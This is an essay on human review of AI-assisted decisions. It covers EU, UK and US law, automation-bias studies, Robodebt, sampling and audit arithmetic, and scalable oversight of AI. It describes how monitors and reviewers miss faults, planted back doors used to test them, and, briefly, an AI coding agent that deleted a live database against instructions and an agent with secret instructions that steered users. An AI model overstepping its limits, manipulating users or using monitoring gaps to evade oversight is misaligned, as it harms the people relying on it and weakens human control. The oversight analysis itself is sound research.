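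The rules cover significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision beforehand, unless it lets them appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the result. The official in the example would fail the test because they did not look at the bank statements. But the rules apply to businesses and not to public agencies, so the applicant could not use them.

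Since January 2025, the other law, Senate Bill 1120, has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The insurer's AI can prepare the case, but a human must make the decision even if the patient doesn't ask for one. Like the AI Act, the law sets no minimum time for the review.

An American housing applicant would have to rely on older rules that do not mention AI. When a local housing agency refuses someone a federal rent voucher, the applicant can ask for an informal review. The reviewer cannot be the person who made or approved the refusal, or that person's subordinate. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state cannot stop a recipient's welfare payments without first offering a hearing before an impartial decision-maker.

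### The two-minute signature under each law

| Law | Does the signature defeat the claim? | What the applicant can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, since the official considered only the recommendation | A finding that the refusal was unlawful or, if legislation authorised automation, the safeguards in that legislation |
| AI Act, probably from December 2027 | No | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
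| UK rules | Only if the official's involvement was meaningful | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the refusal |
| California's privacy regulations | Irrelevant, because they do not cover public agencies | Nothing |
| US federal voucher rules | No | A review by someone who did not make or approve the refusal |

Under the European and British rules, the applicant's main problem is proving that the decision was in effect automated. The refusal letter carries an official's name and does not show that the official spent only two minutes on the case. An agency that regards the decision as human will not offer the rights that come with automated decisions. The applicant might have to complain to the data protection authority, which could ask for records of how long officials keep files open and which documents they read.

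### A right to a well-calibrated machine

In a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq rejected a general right to a human decision. Huq found that none of the grounds he considered, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part in decisions and receiving reasons for them, justifies such a right. People also make mistakes and hold prejudices, and the reasons they state can be poor guides to their motives. Huq instead proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". People could enforce this right in court, and it would address due process, privacy and discrimination.

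In statistics, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% chance of being ineligible should turn out to be ineligible. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 20% of all applicants are ineligible, a system that gives everyone a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between applicants. Huq's right would therefore also need standards for accuracy and fairness.

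Human review can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which cases the human sees. Suppose an AI system refuses 1,000 people a benefit, 50 of them wrongly. A human reviewer corrects two-thirds of the wrong refusals but mistakenly reverses 8% of the correct ones. If this reviewer decided all 1,000 cases again, about 17 wrong refusals would remain and 76 ineligible people would get the benefit. The total would be about 93 errors instead of 50, which is consistent with Huq's argument.

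Now suppose people get a review only if they ask, and 30 of the 50 wrongly refused do so, along with 100 of the other 950. The reviewer corrects 20 wrong refusals and makes 8 new mistakes, which reduces the number of errors from 50 to 38. The same fallible reviewer now improves the result because people who know that the agency has their facts wrong are more likely to ask. If 10% of each group asked, errors would instead rise to about 54. These totals count both kinds of error equally, although wrongly refusing someone the rent money is usually worse than wrongly paying it. A right to human review therefore works best when refusal letters include the facts behind the decision and asking is easy.

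Defenders of human decisions also appeal to dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes Article 22 as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". But an official who signs a decision without reading the file also treats the applicant as an object, so dignity supports a right to have someone listen to the applicant, not just sign the decision.

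Accountability only partly supports a right to a human decision. A superior can discipline an official and a court can question one, but a court can also hold an agency liable for its software. Huq's approach is better at exposing some kinds of injustice, because a statistical audit can show that a system wrongly refuses applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as those from another, which a single applicant cannot see.

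The most convincing reply concerns the ability to contest a decision, which Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). The applicant wants to say that the payment came from an insurer and that the agency should not have counted it as income. A machine could accept this information and decide again, but if it has learned the wrong rule about insurance payments, it may repeat the mistake, even if it is accurate on average. A person who reads the policy can see that the rule is wrong and have it corrected for everyone.

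The two rights are compatible, and EU law already contains parts of both. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors, and must give people a right to human intervention.

### Decisions that nobody can contest

Most of these rights protect individuals against unfavourable decisions but do little to keep an institution independent of the AI it uses. Suppose a regulator's AI wrongly accepts a company's claim that its model passed every safety test, and an official signs the approval in two minutes. The company has no reason to complain. People the model may harm were not the subject of the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR gives them no right to a decision by a human. Article 22 would not help the company after a wrongful refusal either, because the GDPR does not protect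 companies.

Under the GDPR, individuals can also give up their protection against automated decisions by consenting to them, even if the public has an interest in keeping competent people in the institution. Those who do ask for a human get one from the organisation that made the decision, and that person may consult the same AI system.

The AI Act's duties come closer to protecting institutions, because they apply even if no one complains. Its high-risk list covers some AI systems used by courts and some that are meant to influence elections, but not systems that audit company accounts. The duties also apply to each system separately, so an agency and the court that reviews its decisions could both comply while using the same model.

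A few rules require a second, independent person. Under the AI Act, organisations that use AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must generally have two people separately confirm each match before acting on it. The American voucher rules bar whoever approved a refusal from reviewing it. Neither rule forbids the two people from relying on the same AI.

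## What human reviewers do when AI prepares the decision

The value of a right to human review depends on what the reviewer does with the file. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that relied on human reviewers and compared them with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. People in the experiments often followed wrong advice and overrode correct advice. Green concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and let an agency justify a faulty system by pointing to the official who signs, then blame that official when the system fails. Green wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

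That review came out before most officials had used an LLM. Newer experiments mostly support its findings, although reviewers do much better in some settings than in others.

### Correcting wrong advice and spoiling right advice

Reviewers can correct an AI's wrong recommendations, but they can also spoil right ones. Let a be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. Then:

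accuracy after review = a · (1 − s) + (1 − a) · c

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, review helps as long as the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than 12.5% of the correct recommendations. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the limit is about 1%. A reviewer who helps now can therefore make decisions worse after the vendor improves the model.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured both rates among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product but was actually a simulation. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the radiologists' results.

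| Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Overall with an AI that is right 70% of the time | Overall with an AI that is right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

The AI's suggestions were right in 70% of the last 40 cases, and only the very experienced radiologists improved on that, by about one percentage point. If the AI had been 95% accurate and the radiologists had behaved the same way, all three groups would have made the results worse than the AI's alone. However, they would probably come to trust a better system more. Real products also make fewer errors than this one did.

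Advice from an LLM can mislead doctors too, even when they have time to think. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. For half of them, the experimenters planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the planted errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 points. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

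Every group in the trial used AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been alone.

Some people instead reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with a sample of the general public. Participants followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both samples rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the AI never flagged it. An auditor whose AI accepts a false safety claim can make this kind of error, because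 there is no warning to accept or reject.

Motivation may explain part of the variation. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. These workers had no stake in the answers and earned more by hurrying. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for courts and regulators if their experts have time to check the AI's work.

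Experts don't always improve a decision when they override an AI's recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure does not show whether they were right to depart from the recommendations the other 30% of the time. In a study of sentencing, the defendant's race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants got longer sentences.

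### Workload and blame

The official who refused the housing benefit in two minutes may have responded sensibly to the workload. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to read an applicant's bank statements, and the AI is wrong in 2% of files. The official would have to read for almost 17 hours, on average, to find one error. An agency that expects 30 files an hour has in effect decided that its officials won't read the statements.

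The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took a little extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude towards AI also made fewer corrections.

An official who does suspect an error has to consider who will get the blame. Niu points out in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) that someone who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong bears full responsibility, while someone who follows bad advice can point to the system's reliability. Suppose an official is right three times out of four when they disagree with the AI. Overruling it is then better for the applicants. But if the penalty for a mistaken override is more than three times the penalty for following bad advice, signing off on the AI's decision is safer for the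 official. That excuse may not work in a public scandal, when the agency has its own reasons to blame whoever signed, but the official may have signed thousands of files by then.

### How authority moves while the signature stays

Careful reading helps little if the file is incomplete. Suppose the AI's summary of a benefit claim lists a payment as undeclared income but leaves out that it came from an insurer. An official who studies every word of the summary will still refuse the benefit.

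Niu argues that institutions get into this position through small procedural changes, none of which alters who has the final say. For example, an agency might have AI sort its files by urgency, then summarise them, then draft the decisions. Later, the agency might start judging staff by how many drafts they clear. Each step saves time. The official can still reject a draft, but would have to reconstruct the case from the original documents to know whether to reject it.

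Niu takes the pattern from Chinese history. The Ming dynasty's founder abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to concentrate power in the throne, which left the emperor with more reports than he could handle. Secretaries began writing a proposed reply to each report on an attached slip. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or work out his own, and in most matters the proposed reply came to be the decision. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs had gained power just by controlling which documents reached the emperor first.

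These precedents make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how common it is in modern offices. Niu's statistical test is weak evidence. In ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure in a country after its government had put more services online. Digital administrations may hide failures or prevent them, and Niu accepts that the data cannot show which. The main estimate is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

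One of Niu's remedies is to log what the AI left out as well as what it used. For each decision, the system would list the documents it found but excluded, with a standard reason for each. A supervisor could then notice, for example, that the system routinely excluded letters from insurers. The log would not include documents the system never found.

### Skill that fades without practice

Hartzog and Silbey expect people to lose the skills they hand over to AI. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and researchers compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before and after, according to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas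 in 28.4% of unaided procedures before the change and 22.4% after it, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, based on the figures in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after AI was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment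 for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, so they may only have been paying less attention, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unaided detection among doctors at a Japanese hospital who also worked with and without AI over the same three years. AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

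None of these studies tested people who learned their job with AI from the start. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that organisations which hire fewer beginners because AI can do their tasks will later lack experienced people to check it. The paper offers no new data, but the concern applies to audit firms and courts, where juniors have traditionally learned by reading the documents that AI now summarises.

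### Twice the output with the same share undone

The best evidence that human review can still work when AI greatly increases the amount to review comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, but the share that developers later undid did not rise. That share should have risen if hurried reviewers had been approving many AI-written changes with obvious faults.

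The result is weaker evidence of how well the reviewers did. Suppose 5% of changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught 60% of those, so that faults got through in 2% of changes. If AI reduced the faulty share to 3% and reviewers now caught only a third, faults would still get through in 2%, and the company could not tell from that share that review had become much weaker. It would also have twice as many faulty changes in use, because it was making twice as many changes.

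The number of reverted code changes reflects only the faults that somebody noticed. Software faults often show up as crashes or failed tests, and developers can usually restore the old version. But an applicant who is wrongly refused may give up, and the agency's records will show a closed case.

### Robodebt and the Minab strike

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows what can happen when an agency removes the human check. Officers had previously investigated when the income that people on benefits reported differed from their tax records, for instance by contacting employers. The scheme instead spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment if the average didn't match what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months seemed to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed.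 Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and people had to prove they did not owe the money.

The government eventually cancelled or repaid about A$1.7 billion in debts, and in 2023 a royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The method was simple arithmetic, not AI. An officer with a payslip could have seen the mistake, but one who saw only the averaged figure would probably have approved the debt. People also designed the scheme and kept it running after others had questioned its legality, so having people in charge was not enough to prevent the harm.

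In the US strikes on Iran in 2026, a person reportedly made the final decision. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

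A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't establish that review was nominal. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners may have examined many of them before the war. The disputed causes would also call for different remedies. A careful reviewer could have approved the strike in good faith if the intelligence was out of date and they relied on the same records, whereas if someone ignored a warning, the information existed and the review failed. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to know what the person who approved the strike saw, for how long, and whether any warning reached them.

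### Where review worked

Reviewers add the most when they know something the AI does not. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. They seem to have been better at identifying the relevant additional information in the case reports. The sample is small, but the result fits Robodebt, where a payslip would have exposed the error.

Checking must also be easier than redoing the task. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when people can easily verify the output. This may be why citations to the documents helped reviewers of default judgments make fewer errors. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it loses much of the time the AI would have saved.

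The evidence on training is mixed. A general course did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors, but training in a specific tool did better in the same country's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to an AI assistant with training in its use, the same assistant with a generic technology course, or the course alone. The tool-specific training led judges to use the assistant more for tasks such as improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Districts with a median share of these judges resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But the trial did not measure how many errors judges would catch, because none were planted in the assistant's answers. Appeals are an incomplete measure of errors, since litigants do not appeal against mistakes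 they fail to notice.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers when managers measure speed. The benefits agency could put files with planted errors into its officials' training, and allow officials the twenty minutes it takes to read the bank statements when they doubt a recommendation.

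## Which decisions to keep for people, and how much checking that takes

Reviewers do better when they have time to read the original documents, but an institution that uses AI heavily cannot give them that time for every decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's AI agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people read about 50. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action and recommends that they make decisions at defined points instead. Institutions therefore need a rule for choosing reserved decisions, which a person must make no matter how much of the preparation AI does.

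### Rules for choosing reserved decisions

Keeping the highest-stakes decisions for people is the most obvious rule, but it misses harm that builds up from many small decisions, as it did in Robodebt. Under this rule, a housing agency could leave evictions to a person and changes of address to AI. The rule also requires a way to sort decisions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that block dangerous actions, allow harmless ones and send the rest to a person. No person reviews an action that the sorting program wrongly rates as harmless, and people who are sent too many actions start approving them by reflex.

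Another rule is that people should make any decision that can't be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion. In one of its examples, from 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite being told to change nothing. The data could be recovered from a stored copy, though people can reverse only the errors they notice.

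Steps that each look minor can also add up to something permanent. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military AI, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible), and the agent must stop for human authorisation when its running total reaches a limit. With a limit of 1, ten actions scored 0.1 each would trigger a pause. But an action wrongly scored 0 would never add to the total, however often the agent repeated it.

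An institution could also call in a person whenever two AI systems disagree. If the auditor's AI accepts 10% of false statements, the court's AI accepts 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the two would disagree about 108 of every 1,000 false statements, and a person would examine those. Both would accept another 21, and these are the dangerous ones because no person would see them.

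Neither a dishonest official nor an AI system can predict which decisions a random draw will pick. The draw can also turn up kinds of fault that nobody thought to look for. But it will probably miss any particular decision, including the most important one of the year.

### Decisions that change who controls the checks

The remaining rule reserves for people the decisions that change who controls the checks, such as appointing judges, certifying elections, choosing AI vendors and altering oversight rules. A court can correct an agency that wrongly refuses a benefit, but appointing a corrupt judge puts every later appeal to that judge at risk. These decisions are also rare enough for people to spend days on each.

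*Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a similar list for software, under which people always decide whether to change the specification, replace a model or disable a control. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies publish the decisions they will not delegate, and suggest that any decision to weaken the oversight of AI agents could be one of them. They report that Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

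*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws a precedent from administrative law. The US Congress can hand power to expert agencies only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit about "major questions". Similarly, an AI system could do the technical work of proposing a safety threshold for new models, while an accountable person decides whether to adopt it.

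This rule does not help an applicant whose benefit claim the AI misread. It can also miss a gradual transfer of control. Niu argued that authority can move through small procedural changes that nobody treats as a decision about oversight. For example, a regulator that replaces its inspectors' files with AI summaries changes what the inspectors can detect, so the rule should cover such changes too.

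A rule that a human must make a decision also has to specify which human. A president who planned to seize power could satisfy the rule while personally appointing every judge. Human decisions about institutional checks therefore need several people who answer to different bodies, as when a president nominates judges and a legislature confirms them.

An institution can combine the rules, for example by reserving for people all decisions about the checks and all decisions that are both serious and irreversible, and drawing a random sample from the rest.

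### What spot checks can find

The size of the sample depends on how rare the faults are. If a share p of decisions is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the reviewers need

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of decisions that are bad | Cases to check | Time at half an hour each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
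| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

A sample of 299 works about as well for an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year as for one that makes ten million, so a small staff can check a large system. But 299 is enough only if the reviewer recognises every bad decision. A reviewer who recognises only half would need 598.

Spot checks control frequent faults well, because one example can expose the cause. If the benefits agency's AI treats every insurance payment as income, a reviewer who finds one such case can have the rule corrected and the other files searched. But a reviewer could find no errors in 299 cases even if 1% of decisions were wrong, which would mean 1,000 wrong decisions in an agency that makes 100,000.

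Sampling gives almost no protection against a single decisive error. Suppose a regulator makes 100,000 decisions a year, and one of them approves an AI model whose maker hid a failed safety test. A sample of 2,995 decisions has a 3% chance of including that approval. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to check 95,000 decisions, which would take 47,500 hours. Reserving approvals of new models for people would take far less time.

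The sample also has to be random. The 50 transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week come from those its monitors flagged, so staff learn little from them about what the monitors missed. Even if the 50 were chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of including a bad transcript only if nearly 6% of all transcripts were bad.

When real faults are rare, planting known ones is a more efficient way to test reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays and records how many the screeners notice. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no company that has published such a test of its human reviewers. The results would probably overstate how many flaws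 reviewers normally catch, because reviewers may be more alert when they suspect a test. They would also cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

Carefully checking a sample of actions may even catch more harmful ones than having a person approve every action. Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A hurried person who approves every action and notices 2% of the harmful ones stops two. A reviewer who studies 500 random actions and recognises 80% of the harmful ones finds about four. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts this pattern at high volumes but reports no experiment. The approver's one advantage is being able to stop harm before it happens.

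### A small human check on a machine count

Risk-limiting audits are a well-developed way for election officials to check a machine's result with a small amount of human work. People examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If that evidence does not appear, they count every ballot by hand. Verified Voting's *What is a Risk-Limiting Audit?* (2022) stresses that people read the ballots by eye, whereas some other checks only run them through a scanner again.

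Lindeman and Stark (2012) give a version simple enough for pencil and paper. Suppose the machines report that the winner got 60% of the vote. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. These multipliers are 0.59/0.5 and 0.41/0.5, the probability of drawing each kind of ballot if the winner had 59% (one point less than reported, for safety) divided by its probability in a tie. The auditors accept the result if the score rises above 9.9 and count every ballot if it falls below 0.011.

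The "risk limit" here is the maximum chance, 10%, that the audit stops without a full count if the reported winner actually lost, whether because of a software bug or fraud. When the machine count is right, the audit needs about 120 ballots on average for a winner with 60% of the vote, 480 for one with 55%, and 3,860 for one with 52%. About 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's victory there.

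So few ballots are enough because the audit only has to detect errors common enough to change the result. To turn a tie into a reported 60–40 win, the machines would have to switch one in ten of all ballots from the loser to the winner, and errors that common show up quickly in a random sample. In a closer race, fewer errors could change the result, so people must read more ballots.

The method also doesn't depend on disagreement between machines to reveal errors. Auditors can compare the official count with a second machine count, and if the winners differ, people count all the ballots. If the winners match, people still audit the second count by hand, because both machines may be wrong.

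An election audit depends on a paper record that voters could check and that officials have kept intact. Ballots that voters marked by hand are best, because voters may not read what a machine prints for them. Lindeman and Stark warn that without proof that nobody added, removed or altered ballots, the audit may be "mere theater". Applicants' bank statements could serve as a similar record for the benefits agency. Each month it could check a random sample of cases against them, having committed in advance to re-examining every refusal if the errors exceed a limit. Courts would find this harder, because judges often disagree about the correct ruling, and correct rulings in 99 cases do not make up for a wrong one in another.

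### How much human checking an AI judge can save

When people cannot check enough cases themselves, an AI judge could score many more. Suppose evaluators want to know how often a new model answers safely. People score 1,000 of its answers, and an AI judge scores the same 1,000 and a million others. The evaluators use the answers that both have scored to estimate the judge's bias, then correct for it in the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this multiplies the value of the human scores by at most

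1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge is right about the answers no more often than the model is right in giving them, ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier at most 2. Evaluators who would have needed 1,000 human-checked answers without the judge still need at least 500, however many answers the AI scores.

An AI judge that agrees with people very often may still be of little use. If the model it judges is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves every answer will also be right 95% of the time without catching any errors. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, the possible saving in human checking was usually less than half. It was larger only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

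The limit is looser when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum multiplier rises to 4, and 250 human-checked answers might be enough. The limit applies to estimates of an average rate from random samples, not to how many individual faults an AI can find. It matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge and whose safety is least understood.

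### Whether a small human core can vouch for the rest

One hope is that people need to verify only a few AI systems, which can then check the others. If people thoroughly verify ten systems and each oversees a thousand more, ten verifications cover 10,000 systems. Human institutions already use chains like this. Few investors examine a company's accounts, but auditors do, and a regulator inspects the auditors.

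Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give this hope some mathematical support. They show that a person with limited time can cap the chance of accepting a false claim from a far more capable AI by making a series of small random checks. Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The person can test the product with a random list of zeros and ones, which takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person performs five of these tests correctly, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of passing them all.

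More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI responds adequately and the person calculates correctly in 98% of checks, a true claim passes all five checks 90% of the time, but all twenty only 67% of the time. The method requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and a check whose power somebody can prove. It could establish that a hearing schedule has no conflicts, but not that a criminal sentence is just. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only with a second LLM in the person's place, and the results varied by task and by pair of models.

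The main objection is that errors at one step carry over to the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that every step has to succeed, so if five independent steps each work 95% of the time, all five work only 77% of the time. If the ten verified systems are copies of one model, a flaw that people missed in one is in all ten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when AI is used to verify AI, the share of work that is verified can look stable while shared errors grow.

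*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) raises the more radical objection that certificates for each stage never add up to a lasting guarantee, because a supervisor powerful enough to verify everything about another system may itself change in ways that nobody can certify in advance. This rules out a perfect guarantee, but courts and audit firms have never had one either. In practice, verification is valid only for a limited time, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that institutions remeasure how much a checker's errors overlap with those of the system it checks after every change of model.

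People may also need AI to help them understand what they are signing. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. A minister who certifies the ten systems after reading an AI-written summary is therefore a weak check on them. Caputo notes that courts review agencies more expert than themselves by requiring the agencies to give their true reasons and consider all the evidence. The same requirement would help with AI only if people could confirm that the AI's stated reasons were the real ones. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually make AI easier to check in this way than human officials are.

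Conventional software can make the chain more reliable, because a proof checker or a simple comparison program does not share an LLM's blind spots. A comparison program could confirm that an AI company's published results match its raw test records, but not that the company tested for the right dangers. The best use of a small human core is to decide what to test for, answer for the system's results, and be able to stop the system from outside. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the last two jobs to people.

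### Delay, competition and practice

Human decisions take up a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up everything else. If a project takes 50 working days and human review adds five, the review is 9% of the total. If AI cuts the other work to one day, the same review takes five days out of six, and a company that drops it finishes six times as fast. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

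A company that keeps its reviews while its rivals drop theirs may fall behind, so the most dependable remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Pistillo and colleagues propose a milder step, a common standard for companies to report to the US government which decisions they reserve for people and how often their staff reject deliberately flawed proposals. The government would then find out if a company dropped its reviews, although the standard would not prevent the company from doing so.

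Some decisions, such as blocking a cyberattack, cannot wait for a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that a person set limits beforehand, for instance by letting the AI block suspicious traffic as long as the block expires automatically. People would then review a sample of the blocks. People must also be able to act quickly when something goes wrong. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 cases a week, they would need almost two years to clear 5,000 alerts, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

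Reviewers also need practice at finding faults. If 0.1% of files are faulty, someone who reads 2,000 a year will see about two faulty ones. Planting another 50 faulty files would keep the reviewer alert and let the institution measure how many the reviewer finds. Regular practice without AI would help too, but managers under pressure may see it as waste.

### Checks and balances in an automated government

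Several proposals apply these ideas to governments that replace officials with AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that the US government log its use of AI in official records and automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies. It also suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command. Records are useful only if someone outside the executive can read them, so Forethought wants to give Congress's auditors more capacity and give legislatures and courts better AI. But if those bodies bought the same model as the executive, they would gain capacity but become less independent. Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

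Government AI that refuses illegal orders would preserve another check, but a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that the law will always have gaps. People would still have to decide the cases the law does not cover.

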